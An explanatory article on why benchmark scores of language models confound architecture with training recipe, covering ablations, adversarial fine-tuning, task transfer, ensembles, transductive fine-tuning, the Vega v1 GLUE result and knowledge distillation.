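# Comparing language models fairly when their training recipes differ

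## What a benchmark score measures

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Researchers compare these models mainly by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers and a rule for marking them. The usual score is the percentage of questions a model gets right. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that researchers mostly report these scores as if they were the model's capabilities. For example, a model that does well on a set of mathematics problems gets credit for mathematical reasoning. Crediting the score to the model's design is a similar shortcut, because the score also depends on which text the developers trained the model on, for how long and with which extra techniques. If two models differ in both design and training, either or both could explain the gap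 between their scores.

Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting missing or upcoming words in a very large body of unlabelled text. In fine-tuning, they train the same network further on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative". One of the best-known examples is *BERT*, by Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018). They pretrained a Google model, also called BERT, on about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia, selecting 15% of the word pieces for it to predict and replacing most of those with a mask token. They then added one output layer and fine-tuned a separate copy for each task.

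At both stages, an algorithm called the optimizer changes the model's parameters in small steps to reduce the average of a quantity called the loss. In word prediction, if the model gives the correct word a probability *p*, the loss for that word is −log *p*, which is 0 when *p* is 1, 0.69 when *p* is one half, and 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. Loss and benchmark score usually improve together, but a model can improve more on one than on the other.

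Researchers also choose hyperparameters, the settings that the optimizer does not learn, such as the learning rate (how large each step is), the batch size (how many examples go into each step) and the number of epochs (passes through the data). For fine-tuning, Devlin and colleagues recommended trying all 18 combinations of two batch sizes, three learning rates and three epoch counts. They kept whichever did best on a development set, a group of labelled examples held back for such choices. Results also depend on chance, because a random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new layer. Devlin and colleagues found that their larger model was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they fine-tuned it several times with different random starts and kept the best run.

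The standard early example of a benchmark for such models is *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a set of nine English language-understanding tasks. One task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, another is to judge whether a review is favourable, and several are to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Teams upload their model's answers to a website, which marks them, averages the nine task scores and ranks the team on a public leaderboard. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) reports that the top average rose from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 in May 2019, compared with 87.1 for non-expert humans. By early July the top average was 88.4, and Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues proposed a harder replacement, *SuperGLUE*.

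GLUE is no longer a useful test of the best models, but its rules still illustrate the problem well. A model could have any architecture that could take in one or two sentences and return an answer, and the leaderboard accepted any method that could do all nine tasks. It therefore ranked whole systems. The SuperGLUE team attributed the rise in scores to larger models, more computing power, more data and better designs, all growing together, and listed several add-on training techniques that had raised scores further. The leaderboard did not show how much each of these contributed.

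### Architecture, training and noise

A compact way to write down the problem comes from image classification. Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, described a model's accuracy as

accuracy = *f*(*A*, *T*, *N*)

Here *A* is the architecture, meaning the network's layers, attention mechanism and size. *T* is the training recipe, meaning the training setting and its hyperparameters. *N* is measurement noise, which includes variation from the random seed. Wightman and colleagues also include the overfitting that comes from trying many options and reporting the best, since the best result in a large search is partly due to luck.

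ResNet-50, the network Wightman and colleagues studied, shows how much *T* can matter when *A* is fixed. It is an image-recognition network from 2015 that papers routinely use as a baseline for judging new ones. Papers had reported accuracies from 75.2% to 79.5% for it on the ImageNet photograph collection. Wightman and colleagues raised this to 80.4% with a better training recipe, without extra data or changes to the architecture. A new network at 79% would have looked like a clear advance or a step backwards, depending on which ResNet-50 result its inventors compared it with.

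The formula also applies to language models, with two adjustments. The ResNet-50 recipes that Wightman and colleagues compared all used the same training images, whereas language-model developers choose their own pretraining text, so *T* has to include the data. Test conditions also vary more. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) lists prompt style, software tools and the grading procedure among the things that tend to change from one model generation to the next, so a higher score can reflect easier test conditions even when no test question leaked into the training data. These conditions could be a separate variable in the formula, but most of what follows assumes they are the same and considers only *A* and *T*.

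When *A* and *T* change together, their effects are confounded. ASTM, a standards organisation, defines confounding in designed experiments as combining the effect of one factor "indistinguishably" with that of another. This happened in BERT's first comparison with OpenAI's GPT, in which the smaller BERT model averaged 79.6 on GLUE (leaving out one defective task) and GPT averaged 75.1. Devlin and colleagues had deliberately made this BERT model the same size as GPT. The main difference in architecture was that each position in GPT could draw only on the words to its left, while each position in BERT could draw on the words to both sides. But their appendix lists differences in training too. BERT had about four times as much pretraining text, four times as many words in each training step over the same million steps, and a learning rate chosen separately for each task, where GPT used a single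 value throughout. We therefore can't tell from the two scores alone how much of the gap came from letting BERT use the words on both sides.

### The two missing cells

Suppose an old model, trained with a plain recipe, scores 86 on a benchmark, and a new model scores 90. The new model's developers also used distillation, which trains a model to imitate the outputs of another, usually larger one, and adversarial fine-tuning, which trains it on inputs altered slightly to increase its error. Comparing two architectures under two recipes requires four scores, but only these two have been published. Suppose someone then trains the two missing combinations and gets 88 and 87.

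| Invented scores | Plain recipe | Recipe with distillation and adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Old architecture | 86 (published) | 88 |
| New architecture | 87 | 90 (published) |

Reading down the columns gives the effect of the architecture: 87 − 86 = 1 point under the plain recipe and 90 − 88 = 2 points under the richer one. Reading along the rows gives the effect of the recipe: 88 − 86 = 2 points on the old architecture and 90 − 87 = 3 points on the new one. The architecture's effect depends on the recipe, and the size of that dependence is the interaction:

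(90 − 88) − (87 − 86) = 1 point

Subtracting along the rows gives the same answer, (90 − 87) − (88 − 86) = 1. The published gap of 4 points consists of 1 point from the architecture alone, 2 from the recipe alone and 1 that appears only when the two are combined. That last point can't be correctly assigned to either the architecture or the recipe. It is therefore wrong to say that the new architecture adds 4 points, and saying that it adds 1 point is correct only for the plain recipe.

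Other numbers in the empty cells would lead to different conclusions. If the old architecture scored 90 under the rich recipe and the new one scored 86 under the plain recipe, the recipe would account for the whole 4-point gain. If those two scores were swapped, the architecture would account for all of it. The published scores are 86 and 90 in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which case is true.

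Two practical problems remain even when the table is full. First, the richer recipe combines distillation and adversarial fine-tuning, and separating their effects would take eight cells (two architectures, with and without each technique). Second, the interaction is calculated from four scores, so it includes the noise in all of them. If each score varies independently between random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the interaction has a standard deviation of 0.6, and a measured value of 1 point is weak evidence that there is any interaction.

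Devlin and colleagues partly separated the effect of BERT's design from that of its training recipe. They trained a left-to-right model, like GPT, on BERT's larger corpus with BERT's fine-tuning scheme and hyperparameters. This was an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one ingredient to measure its contribution. On the development set of MNLI, the largest of GLUE's tasks, BERT scored 84.4. Without its second pretraining exercise, judging whether one passage really followed another, it scored 83.9. The left-to-right model, which also lacked that exercise, scored 82.1. GPT itself had scored 82.1 on the MNLI test set, which suggests that the extra text and larger batches did little for this task, although the development and test sets contain different questions. The effects varied by task. On QNLI, a question-answering task, removing the sentence-pair exercise lowered the score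 by 3.5 points, and going left-to-right lowered it by another 0.6. On MRPC, a paraphrase task, the drops were 0.2 and 9.0 points. Devlin and colleagues did not report results for a BERT trained on GPT's smaller corpus with GPT's settings.

This ablation also shows a limit of the formula. Devlin and colleagues could not add two-sided reading and keep GPT's training objective, because a model that uses the context on both sides of a word can indirectly access the word it is supposed to predict. Two-sided reading therefore required the masking exercise, and the 1.8-point difference on MNLI (83.9 versus 82.1) reflects the combined effect of changing *A* and *T*. Some pairs of causes cannot be separated by filling in cells, because one of the cells describes a model that nobody can usefully train.

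Interactions also appear in real results. In the original GLUE experiments, Wang and colleagues added an attention mechanism, which lets a network relate the words of one sentence to those of another, to a model built on pretrained word representations called ELMo. This raised the average score from 66.4 to 66.5 when they trained a separate model for each task, and from 67.7 to 70.0 when they trained one model on all the tasks together. Attention would have looked useless if they had tried only the first recipe, and like a solid improvement if they had tried only the second.

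The effect of one part of a recipe can also depend on another part. *How2Everything* (2026), a study of how well models write step-by-step instructions, gave the same further training to copies of the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3 saved at different points in its pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning, which has the model imitate example answers, added between 3.39 and 5.36 points at every stage. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for better outputs, added 3.56 points to a copy saved a tenth of the way through pretraining and 20.33 points to the fully pretrained one. The 20-point gain would therefore be a poor prediction for a model with less pretraining.

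### Three kinds of claim

How much of this matters depends on what a paper sets out to show. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) distinguishes research that seeks understanding through careful experiments from research that builds an accurate working system. For language models, it helps to add claims about efficiency. A paper may claim that its system scores highest, that a particular component causes a gain, or that its method reaches a given score with fewer resources. The same table of results can support one of these claims without settling the others.

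To claim that a system scores highest on a benchmark, all systems must be tested with the same questions, marking rule, prompts and permitted tools, but they need not be trained the same way. BERT's best result on SQuAD, a question-answering benchmark, came from an ensemble of seven models with extra fine-tuning on a second question-answering dataset. Devlin and colleagues pointed out that the leaderboard let rivals use any public data too. The result is valid for the system as a whole, but it is much weaker evidence about the design of one network. Aßenmacher and Heumann (2020), in *On the Comparability of Pre-trained Language Models*, looked at XLNet, a 2019 competitor that led the larger version of BERT by 7.9 points on the GLUE leaderboard, where XLNet had entered as an ensemble. Between single models on the development sets, the lead was 3.4 points. Ensembling probably accounts for a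 good part of the difference, though the comparison is rough because the two leads were measured on different questions.

Showing that a component causes a gain requires much more. Everything else in the training should stay the same, including the data, the amount of computation and the effort spent on tuning. Lipton and Steinhardt complained that authors too often propose many changes at once without proper ablations, so readers assume all of them are necessary when perhaps only one produced the gain. They also granted that ablations can be impractical, and that an ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method. Each pretraining run for BERT took four days on 16 specialised chips for the smaller model and 64 for the larger, and Devlin and colleagues ran their ablation of the training objectives only on the smaller one. Identical settings don't guarantee fairness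 either, since a recipe that suits one architecture better can reverse the ranking. Aßenmacher and Heumann proposed that authors include the conditions in the claim, stating that one architecture beats another on a given task when pretrained for a certain time on a corpus of a certain size, quality and domain. A single matched experiment can't support a much broader claim.

To test a claim that one method needs less compute than another, the researcher either fixes the score and compares the compute each method used to reach it, or fixes the compute budget and compares the scores. The methods may use different training data and settings if the savings come from choosing them well, but the researcher must measure compute the same way for both and make a competent effort to reduce it for each. Wightman and colleagues published three recipes for ResNet-50, all timed on four graphics processors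 of the same type. The longest took 110 hours and reached 80.4% accuracy, the middle one took 55 hours and reached 79.8%, and the shortest took 15 hours and reached 78.1%. A hypothetical rival network that reached 78.1% in 30 hours on the same machines would look efficient beside the 110-hour recipe, scoring 2.3 points lower in about a quarter of the time, but it would take twice as long as the 15-hour recipe to reach the same accuracy. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) is a current study of this kind, concerning models that produce text by gradually refining a whole passage and models that write it one word at a time. It compares ten variants at several compute budgets, measured in floating-point operations (the individual arithmetic steps of training), and uses the compute-optimal setting for each variant at each budget.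 The variants may therefore differ in model size and amount of training text, which an experiment on the effect of a single component would normally hold fixed.

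## Adversarial training, task transfer and other fine-tuning techniques

Two teams can fine-tune the same pretrained model and publish scores several points apart. The simplest method, which Devlin and colleagues used for BERT, is to fine-tune a separate copy of the model for each task. Between 2019 and 2022, when GLUE was still a serious contest, teams also trained on perturbed inputs, trained on a related task first, combined the answers of several models, and trained on the test questions with guessed labels. Each of these additions can raise the reported score without changing the pretrained model.

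### Adversarial fine-tuning

Adversarial training began as a defence for image classifiers. An attacker can make a network misclassify a photograph by changing it too slightly for a person to notice, so developers train the network on images altered in this way. This usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) mentions drops of as much as 10% on one standard image collection and 15% on another. With language models, earlier researchers had instead found that adversarial training improved accuracy on ordinary text, and Zhu and colleagues used it for that purpose.

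It is hard to alter a word slightly, because swapping it for another may change the meaning of the sentence and therefore the right answer. Zhu and colleagues instead perturbed the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent word pieces inside the network. Let *X* be the embeddings of a training sentence, *y* its correct label, and *f*_θ the network with parameters θ. Standard adversarial training looks for the parameters that achieve

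min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *L*(*f*_θ(*X* + δ), *y*) ]

Here *L* is the loss and E is the average over training examples. The inner maximum is the worst loss that any perturbation δ of size at most ε can cause. The outer minimum is taken over the parameters, which training adjusts to reduce that worst loss. A network trained this way has to give the right answer throughout a small region around each training sentence, which makes it harder to fit the training set by memorising it.

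No one can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the algorithm approximates it. It starts from a random δ, takes a step in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and shrinks δ if it has grown larger than ε. Each step needs a forward pass, which computes the network's output, and a backward pass, which computes how the loss would change. The standard method takes *K* steps and then updates the parameters using the last δ. Each backward pass can also give the gradient for the parameters with almost no extra computation, so FreeLB averages those gradients over all *K* steps before making one update, which is like training on a batch *K* times larger. The method is "free" only compared with other adversarial training. Zhu and colleagues used two or three steps, so each update took two or three times as many passes as plain fine-tuning.

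On the GLUE test set, FreeLB raised the smaller BERT model's average from 78.3 to 79.4. Zhu and colleagues also applied it to RoBERTa, a BERT-like model pretrained on about ten times as much text. The gain on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, depends on the baseline. On the development set, FreeLB scored 78.81, which is 1.25 points above their own plain run of RoBERTa (77.56) but only 0.38 above RoBERTa's published score (78.43). On the test set, the single-model scores were 72.1 for RoBERTa and 72.2 with FreeLB. FreeLB also adds three hyperparameters to plain fine-tuning, and Zhu and colleagues chose their values separately for each task.

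Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, changed what the inner search tries to maximise. They kept the ordinary loss *L*(θ) and added a penalty, giving a total of *L*(θ) + λ*R*(θ), where

*R*(θ) = average over examples of [ max over ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ε of *d*(*f*_θ(x̃), *f*_θ(x)) ]

The function *d* measures how far the output for the perturbed sentence x̃ is from the output for the original x, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The ordinary loss trains the model to answer correctly, and the penalty also trains it to answer consistently. SMART's second component penalizes updates that move the model's outputs far from those of a running average of its earlier versions. In the version Jiang and colleagues used, each step required three extra forward and three extra backward passes, and fine-tuning took about three times as long and used about twice the GPU memory.

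The gains over plain fine-tuning of the same model were largest on the tasks with the least training data:

| GLUE development scores | MNLI (393,000 training examples) | CoLA (8,500) | RTE (2,500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, plain | 90.2 | 68.0 | 86.6 |
| RoBERTa-large, FreeLB | 90.6 | 71.1 | 88.1 |
| RoBERTa-large, SMART | 91.1 | 70.6 | 92.0 |
| BERT-base, plain | 84.5 | 54.7 | 63.5 |
| BERT-base, SMART | 85.6 | 59.1 | 71.2 |

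CoLA is the task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and RTE is the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The 7.7-point gain for BERT-base on RTE calls for some caution because the baseline of 63.5 came from Jiang and colleagues' own run. Mercier (2021), in *Efficient transfer learning for NLP with ELECTRA*, lists a published score of 69.3 for the same size of model, which would reduce the gain to 1.9 points.

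It is also unclear how much of SMART's gain on RTE came from the adversarial part. Jiang and colleagues found that BERT-base scored 63.5 with neither component, 70.8 with only the limit on updates, 71.2 with only the adversarial penalty, and 71.2 with both. Each component alone supplies all or nearly all of the gain, so removing just one from the full method lowers the score by at most 0.4 points. Testing only those removals could make both components look unimportant. The interaction is (71.2 − 70.8) − (71.2 − 63.5) = −7.3 points. On MNLI, the adversarial penalty alone added 0.9 points, compared with 0.3 for the limit on updates alone. *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* mentions a broader concern in the field about whether the adversarial examples themselves are what helps.

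The third method, scale-invariant fine-tuning (SiFT), comes from *DeBERTa* (2020), which introduced a Microsoft model with a new attention mechanism. Embeddings vary in size between words and between models, and the variation grows in models with billions of parameters, which can make adversarial training unstable. SiFT normalises the embeddings before perturbing them. *DeBERTa* reports that this substantially improved the fine-tuned models, but it used SiFT only for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on SuperGLUE and gives no SuperGLUE score for that model with plain fine-tuning. With SiFT, the model scored 89.9, just above the human baseline of 89.8. If SiFT added 0.2 points or more, the model would have scored below the human baseline without it.

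That result came in December 2020, about a year and a half after SuperGLUE appeared. Like GLUE before it, SuperGLUE is no longer a useful test of the best models. Developers of today's largest models mostly report scores on mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and they usually test one model on everything without fine-tuning it for each benchmark. Smaller projects still use the techniques. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a team's entry in a competition on logical reasoning, describes trying FreeLB on a base-sized model. The model scored 57.53, the same as with a recipe that used a consistency penalty and needed less computation, and the team dropped FreeLB when it moved to a larger model.

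### Training on a related task first

RTE has only about 2,500 training examples. MNLI has 393,000 and is nearly the same task, except that the model must also separate contradictions from unrelated sentences. Intermediate-task transfer takes advantage of this by fine-tuning the model on MNLI first and then on RTE. Teams have done the same for the paraphrase task MRPC and for STS-B, where the model rates how similar two sentences are. Zhu and colleagues started from MNLI models on RTE, MRPC and STS-B for their RoBERTa leaderboard entry but not for their development-set comparisons, so the two sets of scores reflect different recipes.

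Jiang and colleagues measured the effect of MT-DNN, a close relative of this technique that trains one model on many GLUE tasks together, including MNLI, and then fine-tunes it on each task separately. BERT-base's score rose from 63.5 to 79.1 on RTE, about twice the gain from SMART, but only from 84.5 to 85.3 on MNLI. The other tasks in the mixture may have contributed to the RTE gain, so MNLI alone could give less than 15.6 points.

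The benefit shrinks as the target task's own training data grows. Jiang and colleagues showed this with SNLI, a natural language inference dataset like MNLI. With 549 training examples, BERT scored 52.5 and MT-DNN scored 82.1. With all 549,367 examples, the scores were 91.0 and 91.5. Training on a related task can therefore account for most of the gap between two models on a small dataset, but would barely change the gap on a large one.

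Extra labelled data can also contribute more to a record score than the method named in a paper's title. Zhu and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a reading-comprehension dataset before testing it on ARC, a collection of school science questions. It scored 64.44 on the harder questions, and FreeLB raised this by 0.92 points to 65.36. Adding a stage of training on several question sets together raised the score another 2.39 points to 67.75, which beat the best entry on the leaderboard. On the easier questions, the two gains were about equal. Zhu and colleagues reported the two results separately, so readers can compare the gains.

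### Ensembles and training on test questions

An ensemble combines the predictions of several fine-tuned models, often copies that differ only in their random seed. The other models tend to outvote a mistake that only one makes, but every answer requires running every model. On CommonsenseQA, FreeLB added 0.1 to RoBERTa's published single-model score, bringing it to 72.2, and Zhu and colleagues then reached 73.1 with an ensemble of 20 models. *DeBERTa* reports that ensembling raised its SuperGLUE score from 89.9 to 90.3.

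Ensembling also complicates the headline result for FreeLB on RoBERTa, a rise in the GLUE average from 88.5 to 88.8. FreeLB's score came from an ensemble of seven models per task. RoBERTa's also came from an ensemble, so the comparison is reasonable, but neither score is for a single model. Jiang and colleagues listed ensembles and single models separately in their leaderboard table. Their own highest entry, 89.9, combined ensemble and single-model results, with some data augmentation.

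The most unusual technique is transductive fine-tuning, in which a model trains on the test questions. Most of GLUE's test labels were secret, but teams had the questions because they needed to answer them. In *Bag of Tricks for Effective Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2023) fine-tune a model in the usual way and use it to label the test questions. They then train it on the original training set plus the test questions with those predicted labels, relabel the questions with the new model, and repeat until the process converges.

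This procedure adapts the model to the particular sentences it will be tested on, so the model's score may be higher than its accuracy on new sentences of the same kind. It doesn't reveal any correct answers, and Zhong and colleagues point out that it is common practice in machine-translation contests. They don't give scores with and without the procedure, so the size of its effect is unknown.

Some teams used the structure of the test set in another way. In QNLI, the model has to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. RoBERTa's developers, and later Zhu and colleagues in their own RoBERTa entry, paired the sentences that belonged to the same question and marked the higher-scoring one as the answer, which is easier than judging each sentence alone. In September 2019, RoBERTa's leaderboard entry scored 98.9 on QNLI and averaged 88.5. By January 2022, it scored 95.4 on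 QNLI and averaged 88.1, with every other task score unchanged, probably because the developers had resubmitted answers without the pairing step. The 0.4-point drop in the average is larger than the 0.3 points FreeLB had added.

### Vega v1

Zhong and colleagues used most of these techniques in one submission. Their model, Vega v1, came from a research laboratory of the Chinese retailer JD.com and had 1.3 billion parameters. On January 1, 2022 it led the GLUE leaderboard with an average of 91.3, compared with 91.2 for Microsoft's TuringNLR v5. The fine-tuning method depended on the task:

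| Task | How Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned Vega v1 | Vega v1 | TuringNLR v5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | Transductive | 97.9 | 95.9 | +2.0 |
| CoLA | Self-calibrated, then transductive | 73.8 | 72.6 | +1.2 |
| MRPC | MNLI first | 93.55 | 92.75 | +0.8 |
| STS-B | MNLI first | 93.3 | 93.5 | −0.2 |
| RTE | MNLI first | 92.4 | 94.1 | −1.7 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | SiFT | 83.9 | 83.75 | +0.15 |
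| MNLI | SiFT | 92.0 | 92.5 | −0.5 |
| QNLI | SiFT | 96.7 | 97.9 | −1.2 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | Plain | 97.9 | 97.6 | +0.3 |

Where GLUE uses two measures for a task, the table shows their mean. For "self-calibrated" fine-tuning, Zhong and colleagues first collect outside sentences that resemble the CoLA training set. The model labels them, and any sentence that already had a label is kept only if the two labels agree. The model trains on this extra data and then goes through the transductive procedure, so its training includes the test questions of both CoLA and WNLI.

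Vega's first place depended on WNLI, a task where it had adapted to the test questions. WNLI has 146 test questions, and Vega's 2.0-point advantage there amounts to three of them. Those three questions add 0.2 points to its nine-task average, which is more than its total lead. Without WNLI, TuringNLR v5 comes first with 90.6, two other systems have about 90.5, and Vega has 90.4. This doesn't prove that transductive fine-tuning put Vega first, since Vega might have done well on WNLI without it, and the other systems had their own fine-tuning methods.

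Zhong and colleagues nevertheless attributed Vega's success to its pretraining objectives. BERT's developers had masked words. Zhong's team instead shuffled 10% of the word pieces in each sentence, replaced another 5% with random ones, and trained the model to classify every piece as shuffled, replaced or untouched. A second phase also trained the model to give a sentence and its corrupted version similar representations. These objectives may well have helped, but the report contains no ablations of them or of the fine-tuning techniques, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

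The SST-2 score is the best available evidence about Vega's pretraining, because SST-2 is the only task for which the team used plain fine-tuning with no intermediate step. Vega scored 97.9 and the next-best system scored 97.8, a difference of about two reviews out of 1,800.

Comparing Vega with DeBERTa doesn't isolate the effect of the pretraining objective, even though Vega used DeBERTa's attention mechanism, had the same number of layers and the same width as its 1.5-billion-parameter version, and drew its pretraining text from the same sources. Vega's GLUE average was 0.5 points above that of the leaderboard entry labelled DeBERTa, but its advantages on WNLI and CoLA, the two tasks where it trained on the test questions, contribute 0.6 points to that difference. The DeBERTa entry also scored 99.2 on QNLI, which is typical of the matching method. Differences in the remaining scores can't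 be attributed to the objective because too many other parts of the two recipes differ.

Testing the objective properly would mean repeating the first phase of Vega's pretraining with masked words instead, and that phase took about 20 days on 320 high-end graphics processors. Plain fine-tuning of the finished Vega model on all nine tasks would have answered part of the question with much less compute and no new pretraining. Publishing those scores beside the official ones would have shown how much the fine-tuning techniques contributed to Vega's total.

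### Plain fine-tuning as a control

Researchers comparing pretraining methods often deliberately avoid these techniques. In *Pretraining Text Encoders with Adversarial Mixture of Training Signal Generators*, Meng, Xiong and colleagues (2022) proposed AMOS, a pretraining method in which one network replaces words in a text and the main model learns to detect the replacements. "Adversarial" refers to how AMOS picks difficult replacements during pretraining, not to adversarial fine-tuning. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned each model on one task at a time, without ensembles or task-specific tricks, and reported the median of five random seeds on the development sets, because this would "more directly reflect the improvements from pretrained models". They noted that leaderboard entries for small tasks often start from models already fine-tuned on MNLI. Because results on small tasks are unstable,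 they relied on larger tasks to judge the parts of their method.

Plain fine-tuning removes one source of confounding but leaves the differences in pretraining. AMOS scored 88.9 on MNLI, 2 points above the published score for a same-size model trained with ELECTRA, the earlier method it builds on. As a control, Meng and colleagues also pretrained their own ELECTRA-style model, with a single six-layer network supplying the replacement tokens and without AMOS's new features, and it scored 88.6. The new method therefore accounts for 0.3 points of the gap. The other 1.7 came from differences between their setup and the original ELECTRA's, such as how the network encodes word positions. Most of the baseline scores in their main table came from earlier papers, and only the control run shows how the gap divides.

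The DeBERTa paper makes a similar choice for a smaller part of the recipe. It reports that a newer optimizer gave better results on some fine-tuning tasks, including CoLA and RTE, but it uses the older one for what it calls a fair comparison. It also leaves SiFT out of its main comparisons with BERT and RoBERTa. These choices probably lowered some of DeBERTa's scores, but they made the comparison with those models easier to interpret.

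These techniques also make published results harder to check. Mercier rebuilt the smallest ELECTRA model from scratch and tried to match its reported GLUE scores. Ensembling, multi-task training and task-specific hyperparameters complicated comparisons between submissions, and ELECTRA's developers had also used special data augmentation on MRPC and STS-B. Mercier's model scored slightly higher than the original on MNLI but lower on RTE (61.5 against 68.5). With so many possible differences in procedure, Mercier found it harder than expected to confirm that the new implementation was correct.

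### When an ordinary setting outweighs the method

Settings that few readers would notice can make a comparison misleading even after a team has ruled out every named technique. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) found a case of this in research on defending image classifiers, which measures robust accuracy, the percentage of images that a network still classifies correctly after an attacker has altered them. Researchers had proposed many improvements to adversarial training, but other studies had found that stopping the basic method earlier matched almost all of their gains.

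Pang and colleagues compared the training settings behind 21 methods and found little agreement, even among methods that used the same network. For weight decay, which pulls the network's parameters slightly towards zero at each step to limit overfitting, nine methods used a value of 0.0002, eight used 0.0005 and four used 0.0001. The number of passes through the training data ranged from 30 to 300. In their own experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, a slight change in weight decay could lower robust accuracy by more than 7 points. A new defence that adds 3 points would look harmful if its inventors used the worse value and compared it with a baseline that used the better one.

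Researchers had treated the TRADES method as an advance on basic adversarial training, but a later study got much better results from the basic method. Pang and colleagues traced the conflicting results to different settings for weight decay, the random start of the attack and one kind of network layer. Those differences alone could change robust accuracy by about 5 points. When they retrained TRADES with better settings, it set a new record for robust accuracy against a standard set of attacks.

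The exact figures may not carry over to language models. Pang and colleagues warned that their conclusions might not hold for other datasets, and they measured resistance to attack, whereas FreeLB and SMART aim mainly at ordinary accuracy. Still, FreeLB and SMART gained between 0.4 and 1.1 points on MNLI, and an overlooked setting could hide or create a gain of that size even if its effect were a fraction of what Pang and colleagues found.

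## Distillation, and who pays for the teacher

Distillation trains a model, the student, on targets supplied by a second, already trained network, the teacher. The aim is usually a small model that takes little compute to run and scores nearly as well as its teacher. Adversarial fine-tuning adds a few extra passes through the same network, whereas distillation requires compute to train a separate network and to run it to produce the targets. Leaving out that compute can make the student's architecture, or its developers' methods, look more efficient than they are.

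### Imitating the teacher's probabilities

An ordinary training example has one right answer. A teacher provides a probability for every possible answer. Suppose the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The teacher's last layer produces a raw score for each answer, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

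*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / τ) / Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ / τ)

The temperature τ is normally 1. If the logits are 5 for "follows", 3 for "neither" and −1 for "contradicts", the probabilities are 87.9%, 11.9% and 0.2%. At a temperature of 2, they become 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%. A human label identifies only "follows" as correct. The teacher's probabilities also show that "neither" is a much more reasonable mistake than "contradicts", and a higher temperature gives that information more weight.

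The student usually learns from both the label and the teacher. In the standard version, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced in 2015, the loss is

loss = α × CE(label, student) + (1 − α) × τ² × KL(teacher, student)

CE is the ordinary loss, −log *p* for the right answer. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the teacher's and student's probabilities at the same temperature τ. It is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The weight α balances the two terms, and τ² offsets the smaller gradients at higher temperatures. Developers who distil therefore have two more hyperparameters to tune, α and τ.

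Matsubara (2023), in *torchdistill Meets Hugging Face Libraries for Reproducible, Coding-Free Deep Learning Studies*, measured what this adds to a familiar model. He fine-tuned the smaller BERT model on each GLUE task in the plain way, and then again with a fine-tuned copy of the larger BERT model as the teacher:

| GLUE test scores | CoLA | MNLI | QQP | STS-B | MRPC | RTE | QNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
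| BERT-base, plain | 51.1 | 84.2 | 71.4 | 84.4 | 86.8 | 66.7 | 91.0 | 94.1 |
| BERT-base, distilled | 57.0 | 85.9 | 72.8 | 85.6 | 87.5 | 66.7 | 90.7 | 93.7 |
| BERT-large (the teacher) | 61.5 | 86.4 | 72.2 | 85.0 | 89.2 | 68.9 | 92.4 | 94.6 |

The average gain over these eight tasks is 1.3 points, slightly more than the 1.1 points by which FreeLB raised the same model's GLUE average. More than half of the gain comes from CoLA. On MNLI, distillation closed 1.7 points of the 2.2-point gap between the two model sizes without changing the smaller model's architecture.

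Researchers don't agree on why distillation works. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) mentions several explanations: the probabilities the teacher assigns to wrong answers carry useful information, the teacher's targets limit overfitting, or those targets are less noisy than the original labels.

### Imitating the teacher's internal states

A student can also learn to reproduce what happens inside the teacher. Bui, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) tested two well-known methods of this kind, TinyBERT and MiniLM, in *Knowledge Distillation vs. Pretraining from Scratch under a Fixed (Computation) Budget*.

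TinyBERT minimises the squared differences between the two networks at several points:

- *L*_embedding = MSE(*E*_S *W*_e, *E*_T)
- *L*_attention = average over attention heads of MSE(*A*_S, *A*_T)
- *L*_hidden = MSE(*H*_S *W*_h, *H*_T)

MSE is the mean squared error, and the subscripts S and T stand for student and teacher. *E* contains the embeddings. *A* contains the attention scores, which determine how much each word piece draws on every other. Each layer computes several sets of these scores in parallel units called heads. *H* contains the hidden states, the numbers that a layer outputs for each word piece. Because the student may be narrower than the teacher, training also adjusts two matrices, *W*_e and *W*_h, that convert the student's embeddings and hidden states to the teacher's width.

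MiniLM uses only the last attention layer. The first term of its loss is the KL divergence between the two networks' attention distributions, which are the attention scores after a softmax. The second term compares the values *V*, the information that each word piece passes on to the others. For each network, MiniLM computes softmax(*VV*ᵀ/√*d*), where *d* is the number of entries in each value vector. This gives a table of how similar the pieces' values are, and the second term is the KL divergence between the teacher's table and the student's. The table has one row and one column per word piece whatever the width of the network, so this comparison needs no conversion matrix.

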